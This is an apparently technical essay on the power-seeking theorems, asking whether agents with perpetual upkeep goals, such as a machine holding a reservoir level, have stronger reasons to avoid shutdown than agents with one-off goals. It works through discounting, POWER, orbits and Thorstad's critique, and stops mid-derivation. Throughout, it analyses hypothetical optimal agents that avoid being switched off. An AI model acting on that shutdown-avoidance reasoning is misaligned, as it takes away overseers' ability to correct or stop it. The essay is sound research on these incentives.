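# Discounting, endless horizons and the power-seeking theorems for goals of perpetual upkeep

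## Discounted decision problems, one-off goals and upkeep goals

The power-seeking theorems are mathematical results about optimal behaviour across many possible goals. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019), in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, proved that in many environments where an agent can be shut down or destroyed, most reward functions make it optimal to keep a range of options available. But a result about most goals still allows large differences between individual goals. A machine that has to fill a reservoir is finished once the water reaches the right level, while one that has to hold the water at that level always has more to do, and a shutdown at any time would interrupt its work. The second machine seems to have the stronger reason to stay switched on, but whether it does depends on what "stronger" means and how much the distant future counts.

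### A reservoir with six states

The theorems concern Markov decision processes (MDPs), the standard model of sequential decisions. An MDP has a set of states, a set of actions, and transition probabilities under which the next state depends only on the current state and action. The state must therefore include anything about the past that still matters.

The reservoir model has six states: five water levels, from 0 (empty) to 4 (full), and Off. If the pump idles, leaks and evaporation lower the water by one level per step. Gentle pumping exactly offsets this loss, and hard pumping raises the water by one level, except at level 4, where the surplus spills. A fourth action switches the machine off. The wanted levels, 2 and 3, form the target set, T. A policy is a rule that picks an action in each state. All transitions in this version are certain, which keeps the arithmetic short.

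The theorems rely mainly on two kinds of state. A 1-cycle is a state in which the agent can remain by taking some action. Every water level here is a 1-cycle because the agent can pump gently. A terminal state is one that no action leaves. Off is terminal, which is the usual way to model shutdown. This is rather crude, since a real reservoir might stay in its band for days after the pump stops. The model counts Off as outside T, and this choice matters a great deal.

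A reward function attaches a number to every state. The value of a policy $\pi$ from a starting state $s$ is the expected sum of the rewards along the way, with the reward at step $t$ multiplied by the discount factor $\gamma$ to the power $t$:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}R(s_t)\;\middle|\;s_0=s\right],\qquad 0\le\gamma<1.$$

An optimal policy is one with the highest value. To make goals easier to compare, Turner and colleagues split this sum into the discounted number of visits a policy makes to each state and the reward that the reward function assigns to that state. Suppose the machine starts with an empty reservoir, pumps hard twice and then holds level 2. At $\gamma=0.9$, its discounted visits are 1 to level 0, 0.9 to level 1 and 8.1 to level 2. These add up to 10, as they would for any other policy, including one that goes straight to Off, so policies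 differ only in how they distribute the visits among states.

### The effective horizon

Discounting is used partly to keep total reward finite. Without it, a machine that fills the reservoir today and one that waits a century first would both collect an infinite total over an endless run at one unit per step, so their totals could not be used to rank them. With bounded rewards and $\gamma$ below 1, the total is finite. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) notes that the standard solution methods then have strong convergence guarantees. The same text sorts MDPs by horizon: a fixed number of steps, an episode that ends at a terminal state, an endless task with discounting, or an endless task with average reward per step as the objective. Filling the reservoir fits the episodic kind quite naturally, but holding the level forever fits only the two endless kinds.

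Raising $\gamma$ can change which action is optimal, and raising it further can change it back, so a result for one discount factor may not hold for a higher one. *Adaptive Multi-Horizon Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a small example with two branches. The left branch gives an immediate reward of 10. The right branch gives rewards of 0, then 50, then −50, for a discounted total of $50\gamma-50\gamma^2$. This total exceeds 10 when $\gamma$ is between about 0.28 and 0.72. Below that range, the 50 is discounted too heavily for the right branch to be better, and above it, the −50 is discounted too lightly.

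An agent's discount factor $\gamma$ determines how far ahead it looks. The weights $1, \gamma, \gamma^2, \dots$ add up to $1/(1-\gamma)$, the effective horizon. At $\gamma=0.99$, one unit of reward per step forever is worth 100 in total, the same as one unit per step for 100 undiscounted steps.

Rewards beyond the horizon still count, since only about 63 to 65 per cent of the weight falls within it at the values in the table below. Other conventions define the horizon differently. *General Discounting versus Average Reward* uses both the number of steps that holds half the weight, $\ln(1/2)/\ln\gamma$, and a "quasi-horizon" equal to $1/(1-\gamma)$. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016) uses the number of steps that holds all but a chosen fraction $\varepsilon$ of the weight, which is $\log_\gamma\varepsilon$ rounded up.

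| Discount factor | Effective horizon $1/(1-\gamma)$ | Steps holding half the weight | Steps holding 99% of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 10 | 6.6 | 44 |
| 0.99 | 100 | 69 | 459 |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 693 | 4,603 |

Each extra nine in $\gamma$ multiplies every column by roughly ten, so the choice of convention makes little difference to how the values grow as $\gamma$ approaches 1. In practice, a designer may prefer a shorter horizon than the task calls for. *POMRL* (2022), which writes the "effective planning horizon" in the same form, treats it as a compromise because errors accumulate over long plans when there are few samples from which to learn the transition probabilities. The best $\gamma$ for planning is then lower than the $\gamma$ that defines the task.

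The discount factor can also be read as a probability of survival. Suppose the agent does not discount, but the process ends with probability $1-\gamma$ at every step. A reward $k$ steps away arrives only if the process survives that long, which happens with probability $\gamma^k$, so the expected total reward equals the discounted sum. *Decision-Theoretic Planning* (2011) gives the example of a robot that can break down. *Hyperbolic Discounting and Learning over Multiple Horizons* (2019) derives the same formula from a constant, known hazard rate and interprets $\gamma$ as the probability per step that the episode continues. Under this reading, the effective horizon is the expected lifetime of the process, which is 100 steps when $\gamma = 0.99$.

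Discounting does not account for the kind of shutdown at issue here. The hazard that $\gamma$ represents is one that no action can alter. The shutdown hazard, $p$, is the probability per step that someone switches the agent off if it does nothing to prevent it, so it describes a risk the agent can avoid. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, only this avoidable risk remains in the model.

### Three goals for one reservoir

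Let $\tau$ be the first step at which the state lies in T, with $\tau=\infty$ if that never happens. The one-off goal (an achievement goal) pays 1 on first arrival, so its value under a given policy is

$$V_{\text{one-off}}=\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}],$$

where $\gamma^{\infty}$ counts as 0. The upkeep goal (a maintenance goal) pays 1 for every step spent in the band, without end:

$$V_{\text{upkeep}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}\,\mathbf{1}(s_t\in T)\right].$$

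The strict upkeep goal succeeds only if the state never leaves the band, and its value is a plain probability with no discounting in it:

$$V_{\text{strict}}=\Pr(s_t\in T\ \text{for all}\ t\ge 0).$$

From an empty reservoir, the best policy reaches the band T at step 2. The one-off goal is worth $\gamma^2$, which is 0.81 at $\gamma=0.9$ and about 0.98 at $\gamma=0.99$. The upkeep goal is worth $\gamma^2/(1-\gamma)$, which is 8.1 and about 98 at the same discount factors. The strict goal is worth 0 because the run starts outside T, so it only makes sense if the run starts inside T or is counted from the first arrival. From level 2 the strict goal is worth 1, as long as all transitions are certain. If every step carried a small unavoidable risk of leaving T, its value would fall to 0 over an infinite run.

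A lapse also affects the three goals very differently. Suppose the machine holds level 2 at $\gamma=0.99$ and then spends ten steps outside the band. The upkeep goal loses 9.6 of its 100 units if the lapse starts now, but only about 0.0004 if it starts a thousand steps from now. The strict goal loses everything in both cases. The one-off goal loses nothing, because the machine has already received its reward.

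Versions of these objectives have a long history under other names. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (2018) calls the maximum of $\mathbb{E}[\gamma^{\tau}]$ over policies discounted reachability, and proves that it tends to the best attainable probability of ever arriving as the discount factor goes to 1. Chatterjee, Cinquemani and Lygeros (2009), in *Maximizing the Probability of Attaining a Target Prior to Extinction*, use no discounting and add a "cemetery" set that the process must not enter before it reaches the target. Their applications include aircraft that must reach a destination without a collision. If Off is the cemetery, this is the one-off goal of a patient machine that someone might switch off. Ashkenazi-Golan, Flesch and colleagues (2019), in *Reachability and safety objectives in Markov decision processes*, pair the reachability objective with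 a safety objective, avoiding a bad state with the highest possible probability. Strict upkeep is a safety objective in which every state outside the band is bad.

Ashkenazi-Golan and colleagues also mention, in a footnote, a trick for turning a reachability problem into an ordinary MDP: make the target absorbing, so that the process never leaves it, and pay 1 there in every period. The trick shows how close the two main goals are. Under it the machine collects

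$$\sum_{t=\tau}^{\infty}\gamma^{t}=\frac{\gamma^{\tau}}{1-\gamma},$$

and multiplying by the constant $1-\gamma$, which changes no policy's rank, gives back $\gamma^{\tau}$. A one-off goal is therefore an upkeep goal in a world where the reservoir, once full, stays full whatever happens to the machine. All the difference between them comes from what can go wrong after arrival.

Turner and colleagues' reward functions depend only on the current state. The upkeep goal fits this form, with reward 1 on levels 2 and 3 and 0 elsewhere. The one-off goal does not, because level 2 gives a reward on the first visit but not on the second. To represent it, the model needs either the absorbing target or a doubled set of states with a flag for "already filled". With either change, the two goals are defined on slightly different MDPs, so anyone who applies a theorem to both has to check that it holds in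 each.

### Maintenance in temporal logic and planning

Computer scientists also express such goals without numbers, as formulas of linear temporal logic (LTL), each of which is true or false of a whole infinite run. *Goals in Agent Systems* (van Riemsdijk, Dastani and Winikoff, 2008) writes a software agent's achievement goal as "eventually φ" and its maintenance goal as "always φ", where φ is the wanted condition. The first matches the one-off goal without discounting, and the second matches strict upkeep. *Synthesis of Discounted-Reward Optimal Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (Kalagarla, Jain and Nuzzo, 2020) adds "eventually reach A and remain there forever", which is the sensible demand on a reservoir that starts empty, and "infinitely often visit A", which describes surveillance.

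An "eventually" goal is met once the water first reaches the band, and no later event can undo that. A finite stretch of history can show that an "always" goal has failed, but never that it has succeeded. *The Planning Spectrum* (2011) makes a related point about plans that face an opponent. As soon as the opponent has control, it can violate a maintainability goal if any violation is possible, even if a friendly player might take over afterwards.

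The ordinary upkeep goal, which gives reward for each step in the band, has no exact counterpart among these formulas. A machine that brings the water into the band for one step in every million satisfies "infinitely often in T", but in the long run it earns only a millionth of what it would earn by keeping the water there. A machine that holds the band for 10,000 steps and then loses it for good fails the formula, yet at $\gamma=0.999$ it has collected 99.995 per cent of the available reward. The results differ because the formula depends only on the endless tail of the run, while most of a discounted sum comes from the early steps. *Discounting in LTL* (2014) brings the two closer with an "eventually" operator that gives less credit the longer the wait, which is the idea behind $\gamma^{\tau}$.

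Planning researchers also object to "always φ" as a definition of maintenance. In *Maintenance Goals of Agents in a Dynamic Environment*, Baral, Eiter and colleagues point out that maintaining something involves restoring it when it goes out of shape, whereas "always φ" requires that φ never fail. They find "infinitely often φ" too strong as well. If requests arrive in a customer service inbox faster than a diligent agent can answer them, the inbox may never be empty again, but it would be odd to say that the agent isn't maintaining it.

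Their replacement, k-maintainability, requires a policy that returns the system to the target set within k steps from any state it might reach, provided that nothing interferes during those steps. Their worked example has two buffers that hold up to three objects each. New objects arrive in the first buffer outside the agent's control, and the agent has to keep that buffer empty by moving objects to the second and processing them there. In the worst case, both buffers are full, and the agent needs three steps to process the objects in the second and three more to move the objects out of the first. The system is therefore 6-maintainable, although no policy can guarantee an empty first buffer if objects keep arriving without a break.

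By the same count the reservoir is 2-maintainable, because two steps of hard pumping bring the water up from empty and one idle step brings it down from the brim. But if an operator can press the off switch, the system might land in the off state, and it cannot return from there however long it goes without outside events. The reservoir is then not k-maintainable for any k. Baral and colleagues give a similar abstract case, in which a single outside event opens the way to a dead end. So even this lenient notion of maintenance, which tolerates any amount of temporary trouble, cannot be satisfied when outside events can lead to a state the system cannot leave.

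The literature also distinguishes reactive maintenance, which restores the condition after a violation, from proactive maintenance, which prevents the violation. *Reasoning about Agent Programs using ATL-like Logics* (2012) gives the example of a Mars robot that must keep its fuel above a threshold. In the reactive version, the robot heads for fuel only after the level has dropped below the threshold. Van Riemsdijk and colleagues write the reactive goal as "always, if not φ, then eventually φ". Since "eventually φ" is trivially true whenever φ already holds, this is equivalent to "infinitely often φ", the formula that Baral and colleagues reject.

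The distinction is decisive for shutdown, because a purely reactive machine acts only after a violation, and after shutdown it has no step left in which to act. The optimal policy in an MDP is proactive by construction, since the value of the present state already includes future losses. Dastani, van Riemsdijk and Winikoff (2011), in *Rich Goal Types in Agent Programming*, also interpret their basic maintenance goal proactively, and cite implementations that look several steps ahead and rule out any course of action that would break the condition. They also allow goals with an end point, "maintain φ until ψ", such as holding the band until the rains come, whereas an upkeep goal in the sense used here has no ψ.

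### What "more strongly" could mean

The question is whether an upkeep goal favours keeping options open and continuing to operate more strongly than a one-off goal does, especially as $\gamma$ approaches 1. At least four measures could make this comparison more concrete.

- Share of goals: among all the goals of a given kind, how many make it optimal to avoid shutdown? This is the measure closest to the power-seeking theorems.
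- Price in reward: how much reward would an optimal agent give up, at most, to prevent a shutdown?
- Share of value at stake: what fraction of the value still to come does a shutdown destroy?
- Duration: for how many steps does the incentive to avoid shutdown last?

These four need not agree. For instance, multiplying every reward by ten multiplies the price by ten and leaves the other three unchanged. Comparisons of price therefore depend on the unit of reward, which the definitions above fix by giving the one-off goal a single reward of 1 and the upkeep goal a reward of 1 per step.

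## What the power-seeking theorems prove at each discount factor

The theorems address only one of the four measures, the share of goals. Turner and colleagues prove some results that hold at every discount factor and others that hold only at $\gamma=1$, which apply to many more environments. Both kinds rely on comparing how many options an agent has in different states.

### Visit distributions and POWER

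A policy's visit distribution lists its discounted number of visits to each state. The more visit distributions are available from a state, the more options the agent has there. Off has only one, with $1/(1-\gamma)$ discounted visits to Off and none to any other state, because every policy does the same thing once the machine is off. The theorems can ignore visit distributions that are not the single best choice for any reward function at any discount factor. One example is alternating forever between two states when the agent could stay in either, since staying in whichever state gives more reward is always at least as good.

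Turner and colleagues illustrate their results with a small environment. The starting state has three exits. One leads straight to a shutdown state, and the other two each lead through a one-way entrance into a room with two states. In the right room, the agent can stay in either state, R1 or R2, or move between them. In the left room, it can stay in L1, but if it goes to L2, it must return to L1 on the next step.

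They define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals, and measure it by averaging optimal value over a distribution of reward functions:

$$\text{POWER}(s,\gamma)=\frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\;\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s,\gamma)-R(s)\right].$$

Here $V^*_R$ is the value of the best policy for reward function $R$. The formula subtracts $R(s)$ because the agent cannot control its current state. The remaining steps have a total weight of $\gamma+\gamma^2+\dots=\gamma/(1-\gamma)$, and the factor in front divides by this total. POWER is therefore an average reward per future step, and it stays finite as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

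Suppose each state's reward is an independent random draw, uniform between 0 and 1. From shutdown, every future step pays the shutdown state's own reward, so POWER is the mean of one draw, 1/2. From R1, the agent can spend every future step in whichever of R1 and R2 pays more, so POWER is the mean of the larger of two draws, 2/3. L1 takes slightly more work. Let $x$ be the reward of L1 and $y$ that of L2. If $x$ is larger, the agent stays and receives $x, x, x, \dots$. If $y$ is larger, it alternates and receives $y, x, y, x, \dots$. In both cases it receives the larger of the two at every odd step and $x$ at every even step, which gives

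$$\text{POWER}(L1,\gamma)=\frac{\mathbb{E}[\max(x,y)]+\gamma\,\mathbb{E}[x]}{1+\gamma}=\frac{\tfrac{2}{3}+\tfrac{\gamma}{2}}{1+\gamma}.$$

| Discount factor | POWER of shutdown | POWER of L1 | POWER of R1 | Average optimal value of R1 minus that of shutdown |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.500 | 0.611 | 0.667 | 0.17 |
| 0.9 | 0.500 | 0.588 | 0.667 | 1.5 |
| 0.99 | 0.500 | 0.584 | 0.667 | 16.5 |
| 0.999 | 0.500 | 0.583 | 0.667 | 166.5 |

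The POWER gap between shutdown and the best-connected state is 1/6 at every discount factor. The gap between shutdown and L1 shrinks from 1/6 as $\gamma$ approaches 0 to 1/12 at $\gamma=1$, because a patient agent gives more weight to having to leave L2 every other step. The last column grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. It equals $\gamma/(6(1-\gamma))$, the constant POWER gap multiplied by the discounted number of future steps. So a patient agent has more total reward at stake, but not more reward per step.

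In other environments the POWER gap grows slightly with $\gamma$. At level 2 of the reservoir, an agent that cares only about the next step can choose among four states (levels 1, 2 and 3, and Off), and the mean of the best of four draws is 4/5. At $\gamma=1$ it can choose among all six states, and the mean of the best draw rises to 6/7. The gap to Off therefore grows from 0.30 to about 0.36. Turner and colleagues prove that POWER never exceeds the expected reward of the best state in the environment, so the gap can't grow further.

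They also prove that if two states can reach each other in one step with certainty, their POWER differs by at most $1-\gamma$ times the range of possible rewards. With a reward range of 1 and $\gamma=0.99$, POWER at neighbouring water levels differs by at most 0.01, so small reversible moves hardly affect a patient agent's POWER. Switching off is irreversible, so this bound doesn't apply to it, and it can still affect POWER as $\gamma$ approaches 1.

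### Orbits, and "most" as a vote

POWER depends on which reward functions go into the average. If the only one rewards shutdown, then the shutdown state has the highest POWER. To avoid relying on one favoured distribution, Turner and colleagues compare each reward function with its permutations. A permutation keeps the same rewards but changes which states receive them. The set of all permutations of a reward function is called its orbit.

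The upkeep goal for the reservoir gives a reward of 1 in two states and 0 in the other four, so its orbit has 15 members, one for each way of choosing two states out of six. A fully patient agent would avoid ending up in Off under ten of them, be indifferent under five, and prefer Off under none. The first ten give no reward in Off. The other five give 1 in Off and 1 at some water level, which the machine could hold just as well.

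An inequality holds "for most" reward functions, in the paper's sense, if it wins or ties this vote in every orbit. The formal definition also covers distributions over reward functions, with a single reward function as a special case. When rewards are independent and identically distributed, permuting them doesn't change the distribution, so the orbit has one member and the inequality holds for that distribution.

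The proofs pair reward functions that favour L1 with reward functions that favour R1. For example, a reward function that gives a reward of 1 in L1 and L2 and 0 elsewhere makes the value of L1 $1/(1-\gamma)$ and the value of R1 0. Exchanging L1 with R1 and L2 with R2 reverses the two values. The same exchange turns any reward function that favours L1 into one that favours R1, and no two reward functions turn into the same one, so at least as many reward functions favour R1 as favour L1.

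Exchanging the rewards doesn't always turn a preference for R1 into a preference for L1, so R1 can be better under both reward functions. Suppose L2 gives a reward of 1, R2 gives 0.6 and everything else gives 0, with $\gamma=0.9$. From R1, the agent can collect 0.6 at every future step. From L1, it can collect a discounted average of only about 0.53 per step, because it has to keep leaving L2. Exchanging the 1 and the 0.6 increases R1's lead.

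### What holds at every discount factor

Proposition 6.6 proves that one state has at least as much POWER as another for most reward functions, at every $\gamma$ from 0 to 1, if the visit distributions available from the first include a relabelled copy of the undominated ones available from the second. The relabelling must consist of swaps between pairs of states. Any water level meets this condition when compared with Off, because the machine can hold the level forever just as it can remain in Off forever.

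Proposition 6.9 compares two actions. Its part about POWER requires that the option set after one action contain a relabelled copy of the option set after the other, and that the action with fewer options never lead back to the present state. Its part about optimality has the same copying requirement, and also requires that no third action lead to the states that the two actions make reachable. Under these conditions, the action with more options is optimal at least as often as the other at every discount factor. In the two-room environment, going right meets all the conditions when compared with going left. There are six visit distributions to the right and four to the left, and exchanging the rooms maps the four onto four of the six.

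These conditions are demanding. At $\gamma<1$ each step has its own weight, so the copy must match step by step. Adding one state to the corridor to the right room breaks the match, because every path to the right then passes through one more state than any path to the left.

The reservoir fails for another reason. Pumping hard at level 2 leads to level 3, and from there to every other level, but idling also leads to those levels, so the reservoir violates the ban on third actions. The result about POWER still applies, but the result about optimality does not. The swapping method still works, using a short argument specific to this case. If switching off at level 2 is strictly the best action for some reward function, Off must have a higher reward than level 3, because otherwise the machine would do at least as well by moving to level 3 and staying there. Swapping those two rewards makes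 moving to level 3 and staying there better than switching off, so switching off is no longer optimal. Immediate shutdown therefore can't win the vote at any discount factor.

The size of the majority depends on $\gamma$. A reward function with six different values, one for each state, has 720 permutations. At $\gamma=0$ only the next state counts, so switching off is optimal in the 180 permutations (1/4) where Off has the highest reward of the four possible next states. As $\gamma$ approaches 1, switching off is optimal only in the 120 permutations (1/6) where Off has the highest reward of all six states.

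In a similar calculation for the two-room environment, with uniform random rewards, the share of goals for which shutdown is optimal falls from 1/3 at $\gamma=0$ to about 0.24 at $\gamma=1$, even though the POWER gap between shutdown and the right room is constant.

Short-sighted agents can still show this behaviour. Turner and colleagues prove that for any reward function and discount factor, a different reward function produces the same optimal policies at any other discount factor between 0 and 1. With the upkeep goal at $\gamma=0.9$, the optimal values of levels 0 to 4 are 8.1, 9, 10, 10 and 9, and Off is worth 0. An agent with $\gamma=0.5$ has the same values and makes the same choices if the designer builds the distant consequences into the immediate rewards, setting them to 3.6, 4, 5, 5 and 4 for the water levels and 0 for Off.

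### What holds only at γ = 1

The results at $\gamma=1$ ignore everything that happens only finitely often. To do this, Turner and colleagues multiply the visit distribution by $1-\gamma$ and let $\gamma$ approach 1. For the machine that fills an empty reservoir to level 2 and holds it there, the entries for levels 0, 1 and 2 become 0.1, 0.09 and 0.81 at $\gamma=0.9$, and about 0.001, 0.001 and 0.998 at $\gamma=0.999$. In the limit, all the weight is on level 2. The limiting distribution is called the recurrent state distribution (RSD), and it gives the long-run share of time spent in each state.

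An average-optimal policy is one that picks the RSD with the highest average reward. Three results describe these RSDs:

- Proposition 6.12: if the RSDs reachable from one state include a relabelled copy of the undominated RSDs reachable from another, the first state has at least as much POWER at $\gamma=1$ for most reward functions.
- Theorem 6.13: if one set of RSDs contains a relabelled copy of another, average-optimal policies end up in the larger set at least as often, for most reward functions. The remaining undominated RSDs must share no states with either set, so that the relabelling leaves them alone.
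- Corollary 6.14: if at least two 1-cycles are reachable with certainty, average-optimal policies tend not to end up in any particular one of them. With three or more, the result is strict, in the sense that the reverse claim fails.

Only the long-run cycles have to match here, so the length of a corridor and the rewards along it no longer matter. The corollary requires hardly any symmetry. Its proof swaps the rewards of two 1-cycles, which turns any reward function that favours ending in the first into one that favours ending in the second. The machine can hold the reservoir at five water levels, so the corollary applies to Off without further checking.

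Turner and colleagues also apply this result to Pac-Man with the usual score function removed. Going left kills Pac-Man immediately and leads to a "game over" state, while the other directions lead to thousands of other RSDs. Not going left is average-optimal for most reward functions, even though hardly any of them resemble the real score.

But the RSDs must match exactly, and randomness can easily prevent this. If a ghost moves at random, the player may be unable to reach any particular final screen with certainty, and then the "game over" state has no copy to be swapped with. According to the paper, irregular randomness makes the requirement of Theorem 6.13 hard to satisfy.

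With enough randomness, the conclusion itself can fail. Suppose that storms and leaks carry the reservoir through all five water levels in the long run, whatever the pump does. Consider a reward function that gives 1 in every state except level 0, where it gives 0. A running machine is sometimes at level 0, so it averages less than 1 per step, while Off gives 1 at every step. Shutdown is also better if the 0 reward moves to any other water level, and staying on is better only if it moves to Off. Shutdown is therefore optimal for five of the six reward functions in this orbit, because the agent's only goal is to avoid a state that it can't reliably avoid while running. Without randomness, staying on is better for one of the six and ties with shutdown for the other five, because the pump can hold a level where the reward is 1.

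### Where agents end up and what they pass through

Corollary 6.14 applies to every 1-cycle, including shutdown. Average-optimal policies tend not to end up in Off, at level 2, or at any other single level. The paper gives the example of a robot that could idle in the centre of a room. Under most reward functions, idling in that spot forever isn't average-optimal, but the robot may well pass through it or stop there for a while.

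Shutdown differs because an agent that enters a terminal state stays there. Average-optimal policies tend not to end in Off, so they also tend not to enter it. This conclusion doesn't follow from the corollary alone, because it also depends on Off being terminal.

Even when the theorem shows where an agent ends up, it may not show which action the agent takes next. For example, suppose a car on a one-way street with five positions can stop for good at any of them or move on, and the last position counts as shutdown. With independent random rewards at $\gamma=1$, the best position lies further ahead for 4/5 of reward functions, so the car leaves the first position under most of them, even though leaving lowers its POWER from 5/6 to 4/5. Moving on is also optimal for most reward functions at the second and third positions, and for half of them at the fourth, but only 1/5 of reward functions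 lead a car from the first position all the way to the last.

Turner and colleagues give an example in which the action that leads to more POWER is less likely to be optimal. One action leads to a state with POWER 3/4 and another to a state with POWER 2/3, but the first is optimal with probability 1/3 and the second with probability 2/3. POWER is an average of optimal values, so a few very good outcomes can raise it, while the probability of being optimal depends only on how often an action is best. The two measures agree when two actions lead to separate sets of cycles and one set contains a copy of the other. A choice between staying on and switching off for good meets this condition if the cycles match. Moving along the street does not, because a car that waits can still reach everything ahead of it.

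The same distinction lay behind a long online dispute about a vase. The paper suggests that a robot crossing a room will tend not to break a vase immediately, because breaking it reduces the robot's options. Critics objected that a reward function that ignores the vase gives no reason to protect it. They added that every reward function that favours an intact vase can be paired with one that favours a broken vase, by swapping "intact" and "broken" in every state. The reply was that the claim concerned breaking the vase *immediately*. The robot can break an intact vase later but can't restore a broken one, so swapping the labels changes the structure of the environment.

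A small model shows that each side was partly right. A robot steps from a doorway into the first of two cells and can't return to the doorway. As it steps, it may break the vase. At each later step it can stay or change cells, and it can break the vase as it does so if the vase is still intact. The robot might settle in any of four states, one for each combination of cell and vase condition. Suppose these states all have different rewards and $\gamma$ is close to 1.

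- In half of the orbit, the best state has an intact vase, so the robot leaves it alone.
- In a quarter, the best state is the first cell with a broken vase, so the robot breaks it at once.
- In the last quarter, the best state is the second cell with a broken vase. The robot passes through the first cell on the way, and breaks the vase early only if that cell pays more with the vase broken. This is true half the time.

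Half of these goals eventually lead to a broken vase, as the critics' pairing predicts, but only 3/8 make it optimal to break the vase on the first step. At $\gamma=0$ this difference disappears, because only the next state counts and the two possible next states are equally likely to have the higher reward.

The objection about goals that ignore the vase is harder to answer. Such a goal gives each cell the same reward whether or not the vase is broken, but most of its permutations do not. The orbit of an ordinary goal therefore consists mostly of goals whose rewards depend on the vase for no apparent reason, and these determine which action is optimal for most of the orbit.

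### Dreamland and the relevance of permutations

Thorstad (2026), in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, develops this worry into a general criticism of the argument that advanced AI agents would seek enough power to disempower humanity permanently. He first objects that the theorems support a different premise, about keeping options open and avoiding shutdown, which an agent can do in order to help people or save whales. Turner and colleagues do conjecture that when $\gamma$ is close to 1, optimal policies tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents, but they present this as an extrapolation and do not prove it.

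Thorstad's next objection is a thought experiment that replaces the single shutdown state with Dreamland, a large network of states in which the agent can get from any state to any other in one step but can never leave. Each state has some harmless internal activity, such as counting sheep. If Dreamland is large enough, it contains a relabelled copy of the options in either of the two rooms, and by Proposition 6.9 most reward functions favour going to Dreamland at every discount factor.

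Thorstad argues that this leaves a defender of the theorems with two poor choices. The defender can accept that most agents would go to Dreamland, but then the danger has an easy technical fix, because designers can offer their agents a Dreamland instead of an off switch. Or the defender can say that a sophisticated agent would see that all these states are much the same and value them about equally. But if the number of states in Dreamland doesn't matter, it is unclear why it should matter that shutdown is only one state.

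The share of goals that avoid shutdown depends partly on how the modeller divides the world into states. In the reservoir example, Off can be replaced with $n$ dream states, in any of which the machine can also remain. If $\gamma$ is close to 1 and all rewards differ, the share of the orbit that ends up in Dreamland is $n/(n+5)$, which is 1/6 for one state, 1/2 for five and 4/5 for twenty. A finer gauge that divides the water into ten levels instead of five lowers the share for a single Off state from 1/6 to 1/11, although the reservoir itself has not changed.

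One possible fix is to permute the weights that an agent gives to *features* of states, such as the water level or whether the pump is running, instead of the rewards of individual states. If all the dream states share the same features, Dreamland counts once, however large it is. This gives the second of Thorstad's two options a formal basis, but the result depends on which features the agent responds to, which the theorems do not determine.

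Dreamland has no effect on a machine that has the upkeep goal. Every dream state gives a reward of 0, just as Off does, so the machine has as much reason to avoid a network of twenty dream states as to avoid a single one. Thorstad's example undermines the share of goals as a measure, but it does not affect how much an agent would give up to prevent shutdown, the share of its value at stake, or how long the incentive lasts.

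His last objection concerns the permutations. He considers an agent in the two-room environment that assigns reward 3 to shutdown, 2 to each of the two states in the left room, 1 to each of the two in the right room and 0 to everything else. This agent shuts itself down. If shutdown swaps rewards with one of the right-room states, the permuted agent goes right when $\gamma$ is above 1/3. The condition on $\gamma$ is needed because the agent must first pass through an entrance that has reward 0. Some other permutations make it go left. In the full orbit, shutdown is the single best long-run outcome for about 19 per cent of the permutations.

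Thorstad accepts that most permutations avoid shutdown, but thinks we can infer little about the agent from this, because it maximises its own values and not their permutations. He thinks the theorem is most naturally read as claiming that the agent was lucky to end up with its values and could easily have had others, and he doubts that claim. He values helping an old lady across the street at 1 and robbing her at −100. The reversed values are a permutation of his, but it isn't plausible that he could easily have had them. Adding blackmail and murder to the available actions greatly increases the number of permutations that favour crime, but doesn't make him more likely to commit one.

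Turner and colleagues had already conceded part of this. They say in a footnote that "most" gives every member of an orbit equal weight, although designers may be much likelier to specify some members than others in practice. They add in their discussion that designers usually try to write a good reward function, so we should expect an arbitrary one only if we have no other information. They still think it may be hard to find the members of the orbit that don't encourage harmful power-seeking. Thorstad replies in an earlier working paper, *What power-seeking theorems do not show* (2024), that this difficulty needs an argument. A theorem that assumes nothing about how designers choose reward functions shows at most that they should use some judgement.

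Thorstad seems to be right about the logic here. The theorems count permutations, and a claim about which goals real systems will have needs evidence about how those systems get their goals. But he blurs the distinction between 1-cycles and terminal states, which matters for shutdown. He describes 1-cycles as states that can lead only to themselves, and concludes that agents avoid them because they foreclose options. That description fits terminal states, such as a dead machine, but a full reservoir is also a 1-cycle, even though the agent can leave it. An agent whose goal is to keep the reservoir full may well spend its entire existence in that one state.

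The objection is also much weaker once the goal is known. The reservoir machine's reward function is given in the problem, so nobody has to guess how the machine came by it. Most of the other 14 members of its orbit are goals that no water company would want, such as keeping the reservoir empty or the pump off. We can solve the machine's own decision problem to find whether it has a reason to avoid shutdown and how strong that reason is. The answer doesn't depend on how many of the other goals would also give it such a reason.

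## How the limit treats one-off goals and upkeep goals

Since undiscounted totals can be infinite, a claim about $\gamma=1$ is a claim about what happens as $\gamma$ approaches 1. There are two ways to take this limit, and they lead to the same long-run behaviour if no two long-run outcomes give the same reward. But upkeep and one-off goals give only rewards of 0 or 1, so ties are common. When outcomes tie, an agent may have a reason to avoid shutdown under one limit but not the other.

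### Two readings of γ = 1

The limit as the discount factor approaches 1 can be read in two ways. The first looks at which policies remain optimal as the factor rises. A policy is Blackwell-optimal if it is optimal for every discount factor above some threshold below 1, and David Blackwell proved in 1962 that every finite MDP has at least one such policy. The second reading, average optimality, compares policies only by their long-run average reward per step.

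Every Blackwell-optimal policy is also average-optimal. The reason lies in how a policy's value grows as $\gamma$ approaches 1:

$$V^{\pi}(s)=\frac{g}{1-\gamma}+h+(\text{terms that vanish as }\gamma\to 1).$$

The gain, $g$, is the long-run reward per step. The bias, $h$, is the total amount by which early rewards exceed or fall short of that rate. The IISc slides *Lecture 14 Optimal Conditions and Classification* use this expansion to link the two criteria. If one policy has a gain of 0.9 and another has 0.8, the first term gives the better policy a lead of $0.1/(1-\gamma)$, which is 100 at $\gamma=0.999$ and grows without limit as $\gamma$ approaches 1. This lead eventually exceeds any fixed difference in bias, so a policy that stays optimal as $\gamma$ approaches 1 must have the highest gain.

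The reverse fails because two policies can have the same gain and different biases. Suppose one machine fills the empty reservoir in two steps and then holds level 2. Its value under the upkeep goal is

$$\frac{\gamma^2}{1-\gamma}=\frac{1}{1-\gamma}-2+(1-\gamma),$$

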